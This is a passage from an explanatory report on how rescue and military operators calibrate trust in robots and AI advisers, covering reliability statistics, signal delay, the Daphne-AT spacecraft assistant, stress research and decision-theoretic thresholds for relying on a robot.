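In work where a miss can kill, a crew might want to know that the rover fails less than once in a thousand trials. By the same formula, with 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, they would need to see 2,995 successes in a row. If the rover misses once, the total rises to about 4,740 trials. At ten trials a week, reaching 2,995 would take nearly six years. By then the supplier would probably have updated the software or replaced the camera, which could make the earlier trials a poor guide to the current machine. Even a rover with a real failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would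 have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss.

Crews gather this evidence even more slowly on real missions, because a search can miss someone only in a room with someone in it. If ten rooms in every 1,000 contain a victim, a crew would have to search about 300,000 rooms to collect 3,000 tests. It would also have to discover every miss, including those in rooms that later burned.

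A large fleet, such as Ukraine's ground robots, could collect the data faster if units recorded every failure and ran comparable machines in comparable conditions. The trials also have to be independent. Sixty successes in one house on one afternoon share the same walls, weather and clean lens, so they may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trials.

### Why a training record may not hold elsewhere

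All of these calculations assume that the next room is like the earlier ones. Suppose the rover detects 99 per cent of people in light smoke and 70 per cent in thick smoke, and the crew trains in light smoke 19 times out of 20. Its average detection rate is about 98 per cent in training, but only 70 per cent in a house full of thick smoke. If 57 of the 60 trials were in light smoke and three in thick smoke, this rover would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score.

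The software may also have succeeded in training by using a cue that is useless elsewhere. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* gives the example of a hypothetical military analyst who receives a neural network's classification of an enemy vehicle and an explanation of which parts of the image mattered. The explanation shows that the network focused on the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy doesn't reserve any of its several camouflage patterns for one type of vehicle, so the classification may be wrong. If each vehicle type in the training images happened to have its own pattern, the network could have scored well without learning to recognise the vehicles' shapes.

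The rover's detector could have a similar weakness. If it learned from warm dummies in a cool training house, it may respond to the temperature contrast between a body and its background, and then miss a person in a room as hot as they are. More trials in the same house would make the crew more confident without exposing the problem. The analyst in the imagined case detects the error because she knows something about the enemy that she could not have learned from any number of past successes.

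### How signal delay erodes trust

Expert operators seem to consider this sort of understanding more important than any technical feature. Researchers at the University of Bristol interviewed 13 people who regularly control remote machinery with manipulator arms. Four worked in nuclear maintenance and decommissioning, three in underwater operations, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. The interviews lasted 47 minutes on average and covered how much signal delay the operators tolerated, how fast they had to react and what made them trust their systems. The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on a system, based on confidence that it will behave as expected.

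Delay undermines an operator's confidence in a machine even when it does exactly what she commands. She moves the control, sees no response, moves it further, and the robot's arm overshoots. Delay also forces her to leave more to the machine, because she can't correct it in time. If a rover travels half a metre a second over a link with a two-second round trip, and its operator needs one second to react, it will cover 1.5 metres between an obstacle coming into view and her stop command taking effect.

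One bomb-disposal operator described using a robot to open a car door. As the door swings, the gripper can slip, and the operator has less than a second to correct it. A wireless link could add a delay of a second or two, so he might notice only after the robot had lost its grip. The solution was to tape and zip-tie a crowbar to the robot and hook the door open, which didn't require a delicate grip.

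The operators' tolerance for delay depended heavily on what an error could damage. Nuclear operators and surgeons noticed no delay in their normal work and unanimously called near-real-time control essential. Some said they would refuse to use a delayed system because they wouldn't trust it. Underwater operators accepted much longer delays, and one pointed out that "there's nobody down there". A fault had given one underwater team a variable two-second delay, but after some practice its operators could again replace components and connect plugs. Another operator worked over an acoustic link with delays of up to a minute, but used it only for safety checks and high-level commands.

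These accounts suggest that delay erodes trust most where an unexpected movement could do serious harm, and that practice can restore some of that trust. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not add a delay and measure trust before and after. The nuclear operators who doubted they could do delicate work with a delay had little experience of trying. The underwater teams, who had tried it, coped better than the nuclear operators expected to.

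The researchers ranked what operators wanted by giving each requirement 3 points for every person who considered it a must, 2 for "should have", 1 for "could have" and −3 for a rejection. They then divided the total by 13. A thorough engineering understanding of the system's capabilities and limitations scored highest, at 2.54. Testing that moved from simulation to a physical mock-up and then to the real site scored 1.85. Multiple camera views and health monitoring that explains faults each scored 1.77. Virtual-reality headsets scored −0.46, and control through a virtual representation of the scene scored −0.54.

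An operator who knows how a gripper works can reason about a door she has never opened, but she can't do that just from knowing that it opened sixty other doors. The surgeons, by contrast, wanted to know their systems' capabilities and quirks but relied on the supplier's experts for the engineering. One of them still wanted someone to be able to compare "what it thinks it's doing vs. what it's actually doing".

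These operators mostly controlled their machines directly. Engineering knowledge may be less helpful with a robot that classifies rooms by itself, since even the people who trained the classifier may be unable to explain a particular decision. The operator of such a robot has to rely partly on the system's own estimates of its uncertainty.

### An uncertain assistant for spacecraft faults

Astronauts far from Earth would face communication delays and uncertain advice from machines. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions*, from Texas A&M's Bioastronautics and Human Performance lab, describes Daphne-AT, software meant to detect a fault, diagnose it and recommend a response when ground control can't help in time. Daphne-AT has no body, but a crew member who follows a wrong diagnosis could still lose the spacecraft.

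*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) tested how people work with Daphne when its diagnosis is uncertain. In a randomised experiment, each participant diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults in two sessions. Daphne gave qualitative likelihood scores in the "Basic" session and numerical scores with detailed justifications in the "Advanced" session. Both sessions had a balanced set of high- and low-uncertainty scenarios, so every participant experienced all four combinations of session type and uncertainty level.

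The researchers measured performance, trust in Daphne, reliance on its recommendations, satisfaction and the participants' confidence. Results were significantly worse on all measures when uncertainty was high. Advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. Lower trust in an uncertain diagnosis may be well calibrated, but the participants also performed worse, so trusting Daphne less was not enough to find the right answer. A detailed justification may have given them something to check for themselves. However, the Advanced version added both numbers and reasons, so the experiment can't show which helped.

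An earlier experiment by the same team varied how often Daphne was right. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups, with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person did one session with explanations and one without. Explanations raised performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence. Accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on trust.

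Trust rose with explanations but didn't follow accuracy, which is worrying, though the study's design may explain why. Each participant used Daphne at only one level of accuracy, so nobody could compare a more accurate version with a less accurate one, but everyone could compare sessions with and without explanations. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy. In the 2026 experiment, where each person saw both certain and uncertain diagnoses, trust did fall with uncertainty. People may need to see a contrast before their trust responds to it, and an operator who has worked with only one robot hasn't seen one.

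These were simulated faults, and no participant's life depended on the answer. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study of Daphne-AT with 12 participants. The team has also run experiments in a NASA analogue, a setting on Earth that imitates a space mission. The benefits may be smaller for people who know the job. TWiT (2025), introducing an interview with the team's Daniel Selva, reported large benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews.

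### What teammates know

A mission usually involves several people, so an operator also has to judge what her colleagues know. Senaratne and colleagues distinguish each person's situation awareness from shared awareness, which is the overlap between members, and distributed awareness, which is the combined awareness of the whole team. Suppose the rover's map shows a blocked stairwell, the captain knows that the gas is still on, and the firefighter has heard that a child is missing. The team has all three facts, but no member has more than one. The firefighter may lead the child towards the blocked stairs even though the rover has already mapped the blockage.

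Sending everything to everyone could overload operators. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working in human-robot teams and concluded that the awareness an operator needs changes during a mission. She may need to know very little about the rover while it is searching successfully by itself, but she needs to know at once if it gets stuck. They describe how an operator can lose the awareness she needs, gain it late, have it wrong, have only part of it, or have more than she can use. These problems can lead to missed, delayed or needless actions, and to overload.

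Late awareness is the easiest of these to measure. The researchers describe earlier work that defines the delay as the time from when a robot needs human help to when the person realises it. If the rover gets stuck in the fourth minute and the firefighter notices in the sixth, the delay is two minutes. Other measures are poorly suited to real missions. In one widely used test, experimenters pause a simulation at random moments and ask the operator what is going on, which they could not do during a real house fire.

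What people know also depends on the form of the messages they receive. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) distinguishes messages that report a state without prescribing an action from messages that influence a decision. The captain may receive "stairwell at 300 degrees" while the firefighter receives "turn back". Both messages are correct, but the firefighter doesn't know the reason for hers, and the captain may not know that she has received any instruction. The stairwell will go unattended if each assumes the other is dealing with it.

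### Interaction uncertainty

In *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2024) propose a further kind of uncertainty, "interaction uncertainty", to characterise two-way communication between people and machines. They combine ideas from cognitive psychology, human-machine teaming, multi-agent systems and the analysis of uncertain data, and use a high-consequence scenario to outline how teams might reduce this uncertainty and so support mutual trust.

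One way to test the idea is to imagine a case without the other uncertainties, in which the firefighter and the rover have the same accurate map, the rover works perfectly and the radio loses nothing. The rover stops and her tablet shows "waiting". She thinks it will continue when the smoke thins, but its programmers meant that it needs her permission, so both stay where they are as the fire grows. More information about the room, the rover's condition or the radio would not help. The older categories still cover this case, because the message had two possible meanings, which is ambiguity, and she was wrong about what the rover would do next, which is uncertainty about its intentions.

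A harder case arises when each side responds to the other. The firefighter orders the rover to advance two metres. The rover receives the order, but its acknowledgement is lost. She assumes the order was lost and sends it again, so the rover carries out both orders and advances four metres, perhaps through a weak floor. Both orders were clear and arrived intact, and the rover obeyed them. The lost acknowledgement did harm only because she repeated the order and the rover treated the repeat as a new one.

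More confirmations can't remove the doubt completely. Computer scientists have proved that no finite exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides know they agree, because the last message may always be lost. This is known as the two generals' problem. Designers can still make the doubt less dangerous. They can number every order so that the rover can ignore duplicates, and have the rover display each order before carrying it out so that the firefighter can cancel a mistake.

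Interaction uncertainty therefore adds little as a separate source of ignorance, because counting it alongside lost messages, ambiguous instructions and unknown intentions would count the same problems twice. It is more useful as a reason to examine the whole exchange, since separate tests of the radio, the rover and the operator would not reveal the four-metre advance. It may also help explain why the Thai firefighters wanted a pilot, whom they could ask what a message meant.

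## How stress changes an operator's judgement of a robot

A firefighter may know that her rover misses three people in ten in thick smoke. To act on that at a bedroom door, she has to remember it, notice that the smoke has thickened and decide to open the door herself. Stress can interfere with each of these steps. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether stress makes operators rely on robots more, less or just less selectively.

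### Five kinds of strain

People use the word "stress" loosely for several kinds of strain, which have different causes on a mission and different remedies.

| | What it is | A cause on a mission | What might relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acute stress** | A short-term response to a threat, or to demands that seem too great | A ceiling falls nearby | Safety, or more control over events |
| **Time pressure** | Too little time for a decision | The air supply is running out | More time, or a decision made in advance |
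| **Workload** | Heavy demand on attention and memory | The map, radio and air gauge all need watching | Fewer tasks at once |
| **Fatigue** | Reduced capacity after long effort | An hour of steering through a narrow camera view | Rest, or a change of operator |
| **Moral strain** | Distress over a choice that may wrong someone | There is time to search only one of two rooms | Rules agreed beforehand, or shared responsibility |

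Fear and overload often occur together, but not always. A bomb-disposal operator may be frightened but have all afternoon to work, and someone supervising three rovers in an empty training house may be overloaded but safe.

Researchers can easily confuse stress with time pressure. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) point out in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* that time pressure may cause stress but isn't the same thing. They cite an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people relied on automation more when they had less time. Those people may have been stressed, or they may just have had no time to do anything except accept the automation's answer. If lack of time was the cause, a fire captain could improve her crew's decisions by giving them more time, even if the fire stayed just as frightening.

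### From the body to the decision

When a ceiling falls near the firefighter, her body responds through two systems described in *Stress and Cognition in Humans*, an editorial on experimental research. The autonomic nervous system releases hormones such as adrenaline, which acts within seconds. A second system, which links the brain to the adrenal glands, releases cortisol and related hormones. Cortisol usually takes twenty minutes or more to peak, so it may still be rising when she has reached the next floor and feels calmer.

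Both systems also affect the brain. McGuire and Bernkopf summarise research in which stress impaired the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people direct their attention and combine information. People then tend to rely more on intuition and less on deliberation. In an experiment by Margittai and colleagues, people given hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, did worse on a test that rewards analysis over intuition.

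Suppose a colleague finds someone in a room that the rover had marked clear, and this is the rover's second miss on the same floor. A firefighter who was calm would connect the two misses and start opening doors herself. Under stress, she may focus so narrowly on the rescue that she doesn't notice the map had shown that room as clear. If she does notice, she may have forgotten the first miss. If she remembers both, she may still keep to her original search routine, because changing a plan takes mental effort. In each case she checks the rover less than its record warrants.

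McGuire and Bernkopf make a similar prediction, based on earlier research in which stress weakened people's ability to learn from feedback. A stressed person might keep relying on a system that turns out worse than expected. By the same reasoning, a firefighter who began the mission distrusting the rover might not notice that it had been right all day, and so might keep distrusting it.

### What the pooled experiments found

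Much of the evidence for these effects comes from a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, by Shields and two colleagues. They found that acute stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules. Stress had mixed effects on inhibition, making people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back a habitual response. A stressed operator might therefore be more distracted by radio chatter but less likely to press "confirm" out of habit.

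Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, accepted the value of the meta-analysis but disputed how it had classified the tests of inhibition. These included the forward span task, in which people repeat a list in the order they heard it, and which Dang considered a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the classification followed earlier research and that the literature did not strongly support Dang's alternative. Because they disagree mainly about inhibition, the evidence is firmer that a stressed operator will forget the rover's misses than that the radio will distract her.

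Single experiments don't always agree with the pooled result. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching that is not modulated...* reports that stress briefly improved task-switching, a skill it impaired in the meta-analysis, and that exercise did not change this benefit. The editorial on stress and cognition calls the findings on attention inconsistent "at best" and introduces an experiment in which acute stress improved concentration.

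Most of this research took place in laboratories, where nobody was in danger. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* is an exception because it tested cadets before and after military parachute jumps. Some of their attention scores improved. The researchers suggest that the basic skills they tested, such as processing items in sequence and searching for a target, may be less vulnerable to stress than the skills in the meta-analysis. The cadets may also have benefited from having taken the test before, and the jump was over when they retook it. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that real danger simply makes people think worse.

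Stress might also change how much risk people accept, and so how readily a firefighter would leave a room to the rover. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a second meta-analysis found that stress significantly affected decisions only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) had 194 people choose between gambles on a coin toss after either a stressful group task or a calm one. Stress did not significantly change how much risk they took, and a further analysis favoured the conclusion that it had no effect. Of 16 earlier experiments with similar methods, some found more risk-taking under stress, some less, and some no difference.

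Parslow and Rose suspect that researchers have sometimes mistaken errors for preferences. They imagine two people with the same attitude to risk, one of whom sometimes picks the wrong gamble by accident. That person can appear more cautious if the researcher counts safe choices. The same problem could affect measurements of a firefighter's reliance on a rover. If she misread the map and opened the door of a room she had meant to leave to the rover, an observer would conclude that she distrusted it.

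### The inverted-U curve

According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a popular account of stress, performance improves with arousal up to an optimum and then declines, along a curve shaped like an upside-down U. On this account, a slightly nervous operator would do best, and a terrified one would do as badly as a drowsy one. The law is named after two psychologists who published experiments on mice in 1908.

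*A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* explains that in the original experiments, high arousal did harm only on harder tasks. Influential work in the 1950s dropped this difference between easy and hard tasks and kept only the single curve. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* traces this simplification to the psychologist Donald Hebb. It also quotes a review from before this simplification took hold, which said that strong punishment worked best for teaching animals simple habits, such as telling black from white, and mild punishment worked best for difficult distinctions.

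Fear might do no harm when a firefighter drives the rover down an empty corridor, an easy task she has practised many times, but it could do a lot of harm when she has the harder task of deciding whether a "clear" mark is reliable in a very hot room. Because she is still driving well, she and her captain may not realise that her judgement of the rover has become worse.

The simple curve also predicts very little unless someone can say beforehand where the optimum is. Without that, we can fit any result to the curve afterwards by placing a crew that did well near the top and one that did badly on either side, which doesn't help a captain decide whom to send in.

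### The Vincennes and research on decisions under stress

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

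The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its psychologists studied how teams in a ship's combat centre make decisions, developed training that used realistic scenarios, and designed displays that showed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat.

In the Vincennes case, the machine had the right altitude and nobody decided to disregard it, but some of the crew believed that the data supported what they feared. This mistake doesn't fit neatly into overtrust or undertrust. A firefighter who trusts her rover completely could make the same sort of mistake by reading "unknown" as "clear" because she is desperate to move on. A questionnaire about her trust would not detect this.

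### A stressful interview and two AI partners

McGuire and Bernkopf tested whether stress changes how people use a machine's advice. Their 80 participants at the Naval Postgraduate School were nearly all active-duty military, and 63 were men. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method that stresses people by having others judge them in a situation they can't control, typically a mock job interview followed by mental arithmetic. The rest did a harmless version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the first group.

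The participants then did 100 rounds of a task in which they predicted whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3. In each round they chose a number, saw the choice of an AI partner and made a final decision. One partner, ALEX, was right 90 per cent of the time, and the other, SAML, 60 per cent. The researchers had told everyone that both were about 90 per cent reliable. Each correct answer earned 40 cents, but only half of the participants knew this while they played. The researchers measured reliance by how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

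People relied on ALEX more than on SAML. Across the whole sample, neither stress nor knowing about the money significantly changed reliance, but differences appeared among the men. Among men who didn't know about the money, those under stress relied on ALEX less than those who were calm. Stress made no such difference among men who knew. Stressed men who knew about the money relied on ALEX 27 percentage points more than on SAML, compared with 10 points more for stressed men who didn't know. Reliance on SAML stayed between 51 and 60 per cent in every condition.

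Across the whole sample, participants motivated by knowing about the pay also estimated ALEX's reliability more accurately. Stress had only one effect across the whole sample, which the researchers had not predicted. Stressed participants reported more trust in both AIs but did not rely on them more.

People took longer to reject an AI's advice than to accept it, and were slowest when they rejected ALEX's advice under stress with money at stake. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the delay as a sign of more deliberate thought, but it could also be hesitation, and slower decisions aren't necessarily better. Decisions took little more than a second on average, so the slowest participants weren't deliberating for long.

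The researchers treat reliance as accurate when it is close to an AI's reliability, such as following ALEX 90 per cent of the time. However, participants would have won more money by switching to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with either partner, unless they had a special reason to be sure of their own. Participants and AIs disagreed in 56 per cent of rounds, which is what one would expect if participants' first choices were right about half the time and their errors were unrelated to the AIs'. On those assumptions, ALEX would be right in about 86 per cent of disagreements and the participant in about 10 per cent. Even SAML would be right in 50 per cent, against 33 per cent for the participant. The stressed men who relied on ALEX less were therefore giving up money, and nearly everyone relied on SAML too little.

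The effect of stress on reliance appeared in only one part of the sample and was not large compared with the uncertainty. Because of COVID closures, the researchers recruited fewer people than planned, and the sample had too few women to compare the sexes. The advisers were programs on a screen, and a mistake cost 40 cents. The experiment is still unusually informative because each person used both a good and a poor adviser, so the researchers could see whether stress affected people's ability to tell them apart.

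### Stress from an imagined emergency

A smaller experiment found the opposite effect on stated trust. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, divided 36 people into three groups and asked each group to spend three minutes imagining themselves in a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency. They then planned a quarantine schedule and chose supplies, for themselves and for a group, in varying order. An on-screen adviser called NAO recommended an option each time, and participants could accept it or keep their own.

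On a seven-point scale, trust in the robot NAO averaged 3.7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they took its advice. When choosing supplies for a group, high-stress participants accepted 55 per cent of the recommendations that differed from their own choice, and low-stress participants accepted 30 per cent. With twelve people in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. But six high-stress participants said afterwards that they had listened to NAO more when others would be affected, and one said they had felt unsure and assumed that an algorithm must know better.

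If that pattern is real, it would worry a rescue commander. Someone who trusts a machine less may rely on it more when other people's lives depend on the choice, because she trusts herself even less. The experiment can't show whether that would be a mistake, because the questions had no correct answers. It also relied on people's imaginations to cause stress, a method the researchers consider inadequate.

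The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why stated trust rose in one and fell in the other. The military participants had just been through an unpleasant interview unrelated to their AI partners, and they could learn during the task how good each partner was. In the other experiment, participants imagined being quarantined in the same emergency in which NAO advised them, and they never found out whether its advice was right. In both experiments, stated trust changed under stress, but reliance did not change significantly across the whole group.

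### Hard work with a real robot

An operator's workload can rise without any threat. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 54 people build pyramids of ten blocks with a robot arm. The arm placed some blocks by itself, and the participants placed the others by steering it from a keyboard. In the easiest session they watched the blocks directly. In a harder one they saw them only through two cameras, and in the hardest the researchers inverted the camera images. The order of the sessions varied between participants. Participants could take over from the robot, but they then lost the reward for that step. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost all their rewards from that session.

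Participants trusted the robot more after the hardest session than after the easiest. The difference was barely significant in their questionnaire answers but clearer in a game where they shared money with the robot. The robot worked as consistently in the hardest session as in the others, but people took about seven times as long as the robot on each step and often came close to the time limit. It therefore made sense to leave more of the work to the robot, but its ability hadn't changed, so well-calibrated ratings of that ability should have stayed the same. Participants may have been rating the robot relative to how much they were struggling themselves.

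In the hardest session, the people whose workload rose most gained the least trust in the robot. Those who felt overwhelmed may have blamed the robot, or those who already trusted it may have intervened less, which reduced their workload. Both explanations are consistent with the experiment's results.

Other findings are mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a missile-defence game in which heavy workload lowered trust in a robotic assistant, and studies in which overloaded people relied on a machine's advice even though they doubted it.

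Workload can also matter more than how a robot communicates. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes an American army experiment in which 32 people worked with a simulated robot. While the robot searched a building, they identified people moving through the surrounding area. Their workload affected their performance more than whether the robot's communication style was directive or non-directive. Giving an overloaded firefighter one less task may therefore help her more than rewording a rover's messages.

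### The German nuclear exercise

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when operators' workload came from a realistic mission instead of being set by researchers in a laboratory. KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation, invited the research team to a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe, where they trained as operators and drove the robots themselves. Their main robot, Telemax, is a tracked machine with a jointed arm. A second, smaller robot followed it to give the operator a view of Telemax from outside.

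In a warm-up mission, the operators drove Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and stacked small wooden pieces with its gripper in poor light, while the video lagged behind the robot's movements. The main mission was a mock radiation accident. The operator hooked a wire loop over a door handle, reversed the robot while controlling the arm to let the door swing open, and drove up a steep ramp at the threshold. The operator then had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container, close the lid and drive back out.

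The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Of the three trainees who attempted it, two needed instructions from a team member standing near the robot to get it out safely. In a real accident, radiation would probably have kept that person away. Operators made many unnecessary movements of the robot and its arm, which the researchers saw as a sign of growing fatigue. Such movements might also let a computer estimate an operator's workload. The operators found the exercise exceptionally stressful, although they knew that the radioactive object was harmless.

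Chiou and colleagues conclude that demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poor performance. The operator had to see through cameras with a narrow view and unreliable picture quality while controlling the robot and its many-jointed arm by hand, and tired quickly. The researchers didn't want formal measurements to disrupt the exercise, so their evidence consists of their own experience, informal conversations, notes, photographs and videos. It therefore describes the problem convincingly but can't separate fatigue from workload or acute stress, which all built up over the same hour.

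The exercise also doesn't show how strain affects trust in a robot's decisions, because Telemax doesn't make any. KHG operates all its robots by remote control. Chiou and colleagues recommend adding autonomous functions gradually, with a person still in control, partly to reduce the operator's burden. If Telemax could open the door by itself, its operator would have much less steering to do, but she would also have to judge, through the same narrow cameras, whether the robot had interpreted the door correctly. How much attention she saved would depend on how often she needed to check.

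### Moral strain and responsibility

A robot's advice might ease an operator's moral strain by making a hard choice seem less like her own. Schelble and colleagues reported in 2026 that advice from an AI was associated with lower stress and a weaker sense of responsibility. For an operator deciding which of two rooms to search, lower stress might leave more attention for checking the advice, but feeling less responsible would give her less reason to check it, even though she would be just as accountable to the families afterwards.

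Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied military cadets over three months of teaming. About half of the cadets changed their judgement on moral questions after receiving advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. The result doesn't show that moral strain made them more open to advice, since people often take advice on hard questions when they are calm.

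### More reliance, less, or less selective

These studies don't support a general rule that stress increases or decreases people's reliance on machines. Stated trust rose after a stressful interview and when a building task became harder, but fell after an imagined emergency. Overall reliance didn't change significantly in either of the experiments on acute stress. The clearest reports of increased reliance involve time pressure and heavy workload, when people may have no practical way to do the checking themselves.

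Stress may instead make people distinguish less between good and bad advice when deciding what to rely on. This fits the meta-analysis, since someone who forgets a robot's errors can't adjust to them. It also fits the naval experiment, where the men who didn't know about the money relied less on the better AI under stress and about as much as before on the worse one.

Average reliance can hide a stressed operator's reduced ability to judge when to rely on a robot. Suppose a calm firefighter relies on a rover to search 90 per cent of rooms in light smoke, where it detects 99 per cent of people, and 30 per cent of rooms in thick smoke, where it detects 70 per cent. Under stress, she chooses at random whether to use it in four rooms out of ten. Her reliance falls to 74 per cent in light smoke (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50) and rises to 38 per cent in thick smoke. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds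 of room, it falls only from 60 to 56 per cent.

The consequences are worse than that small change suggests. Assume a floor has ten rooms of each kind, one victim who is equally likely to be in any of them, and hand searches that never fail. The calm firefighter searches eight rooms by hand on average and has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the victim. Under stress she searches nearly nine, but the chance of a miss rises to about 6 per cent because more of her effort goes into rooms where the rover didn't need her help.

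No study described here has tested this with a real robot. The naval participants and the people in the imagined quarantine used on-screen advisers. Guo and colleagues used a real robot arm, but it was equally reliable in every session, so participants had no chance to tell a good robot from a poor one. The army experiment used a simulated robot, and the German exercise used a real one that made no decisions. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give stressed and calm operators the same robot, both in conditions where it works well and in conditions where it doesn't.

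Firefighters also have a much stronger motive than 40 cents to find out whether a machine is right. Stress did not detectably harm reliance on the better AI among the naval men who knew about the money, so a crew with lives at stake might keep its judgement better than the laboratory results suggest. But the money motivated those men without frightening them. In a burning building, the same danger gives a firefighter a reason to pay attention and causes her stress, so experiments that vary the danger itself come closer to her situation.

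## Why accurate trust matters more as the stakes rise

A fire captain needs a gas valve shut in a burning plant. She can send a rover or a firefighter. The firefighter is more likely to succeed but would take longer and might be hurt. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a simple way to compare these options. The better choice can change as the harm from a mistake grows, even if the rover and the firefighter stay the same.

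### When relying on the robot is the better choice

Let p be the robot's chance of being right, q the person's chance of being right if she acts alone, L the loss from an error, and c the extra burden of acting alone, such as time or effort. Relying on the robot has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − q)L + c. Relying on the robot is therefore better when p > q − c/L.

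The threshold for the robot's reliability is q − c/L. It is lower than q because acting alone has a drawback, c, so a robot can be worth using even if it does the job slightly worse than a person. If L grows while c stays fixed, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches q.

For example, a robot might be right 90 per cent of the time and a person 95 per cent, with an extra loss of 20 when the person acts alone. Losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same throughout.

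| Loss from an error (L) | Reliability the robot needs | Expected loss from relying | Expected loss from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 10 | 25 |
| 400 | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 100 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 94.8% | 1,000 | 520 |

At L = 100 the operator should rely on the robot, and at L = 1,000 she should do the job herself. The better choice changes at L = 400, where her five-point advantage in accuracy exactly offsets the 20 she gives up to get it. So a crew that was right to rely on a rover to map empty warehouses can't assume it should rely on the same rover, with the same error rate, to search an occupied building.

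*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) uses a similar model, in which a person either accepts a system's recommendation without penalty or incurs a penalty for solving the task herself. It assumes that she is equally accurate on every task and that the system's stated confidence matches its reliability, but neither assumption is likely to hold in a burning building.

Using the rule also requires the right p. If only one bedroom in ten is occupied, a rover that misses three people in ten is still right about 97 per cent of the time when it marks a bedroom clear. L also depends on the report, because a wrong "clear" can lead to a death, while a wrong "person found" wastes a few minutes. A firefighter can therefore sensibly act on every "person found" and still open some of the doors marked clear.

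### What misjudging the robot costs

An operator has to act on her estimate of p. A poor estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true value. This is the basis for the idea that trust can be "good enough". If the estimate falls on the wrong side, the expected loss from the mistake is L multiplied by the distance between the robot's true reliability and the threshold.

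Suppose she believes the 90 per cent robot is right 96 per cent of the time. At L = 100 her overtrust does no harm, since she should rely on the robot anyway. At L = 1,000 she still relies on it and loses an extra 30 on average. At L = 10,000 the same six-point overestimate loses her an extra 480 on average.

Undertrust is less straightforward because its penalty keeps growing with the stakes only if the robot is more accurate than the person. Refusing the 90 per cent robot adds 15 to the expected loss at L = 100, but this penalty shrinks as L rises and vanishes at 400, after which refusing is correct. An operator who takes a 98 per cent robot for a 90 per cent one will do the job herself at L = 1,000, with an expected loss of 70 instead of 20. At L = 10,000, the same mistake raises her expected loss by 320. She could lose as much by overrating her own accuracy, since the choice depends on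 the difference between p and q.

These figures hold only if c stays fixed, and it may not when acting alone means sending a person into danger. In the gas valve example, the rover might have a 90 per cent chance of shutting the valve and a firefighter 95 per cent. If the valve stays open, a trapped worker will die. A firefighter who goes in has a 6 per cent chance of being killed. Sending the rover would lead to an average of 0.10 deaths, and sending the firefighter would lead to 0.11 (0.05 for the worker and 0.06 for the firefighter). The captain should therefore send the rover, even though the firefighter is more likely to shut the valve.

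If the captain thinks the rover has only an 85 per cent chance of shutting the valve, she will send the firefighter, and over a hundred such missions about one more person will die because she undertrusts the rover. She may never discover her mistake, because the firefighters she sends will shut the valve more often than the rover would have.

With two trapped workers, the expected loss is 0.20 lives with the rover and 0.16 with the firefighter, so the captain should send the firefighter. But if the fire has also doubled the danger inside, the expected loss with the firefighter is 0.22, and the rover is again the better choice. The threshold rises towards q only when the stakes grow faster than the danger to the person who would replace the robot, and in a fire the same flames often threaten both the trapped workers and the firefighter. The calculation also counts every life equally, whereas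 a commander may feel a special duty to her crew or to the public.

### When a check is worth its time

Operators can often check a robot's work without redoing all of it. If a check costs k and catches a fraction d of the robot's errors in time to correct them, it reduces the expected loss by (1 − p)dL. The check is worth doing when (1 − p)dL > k.

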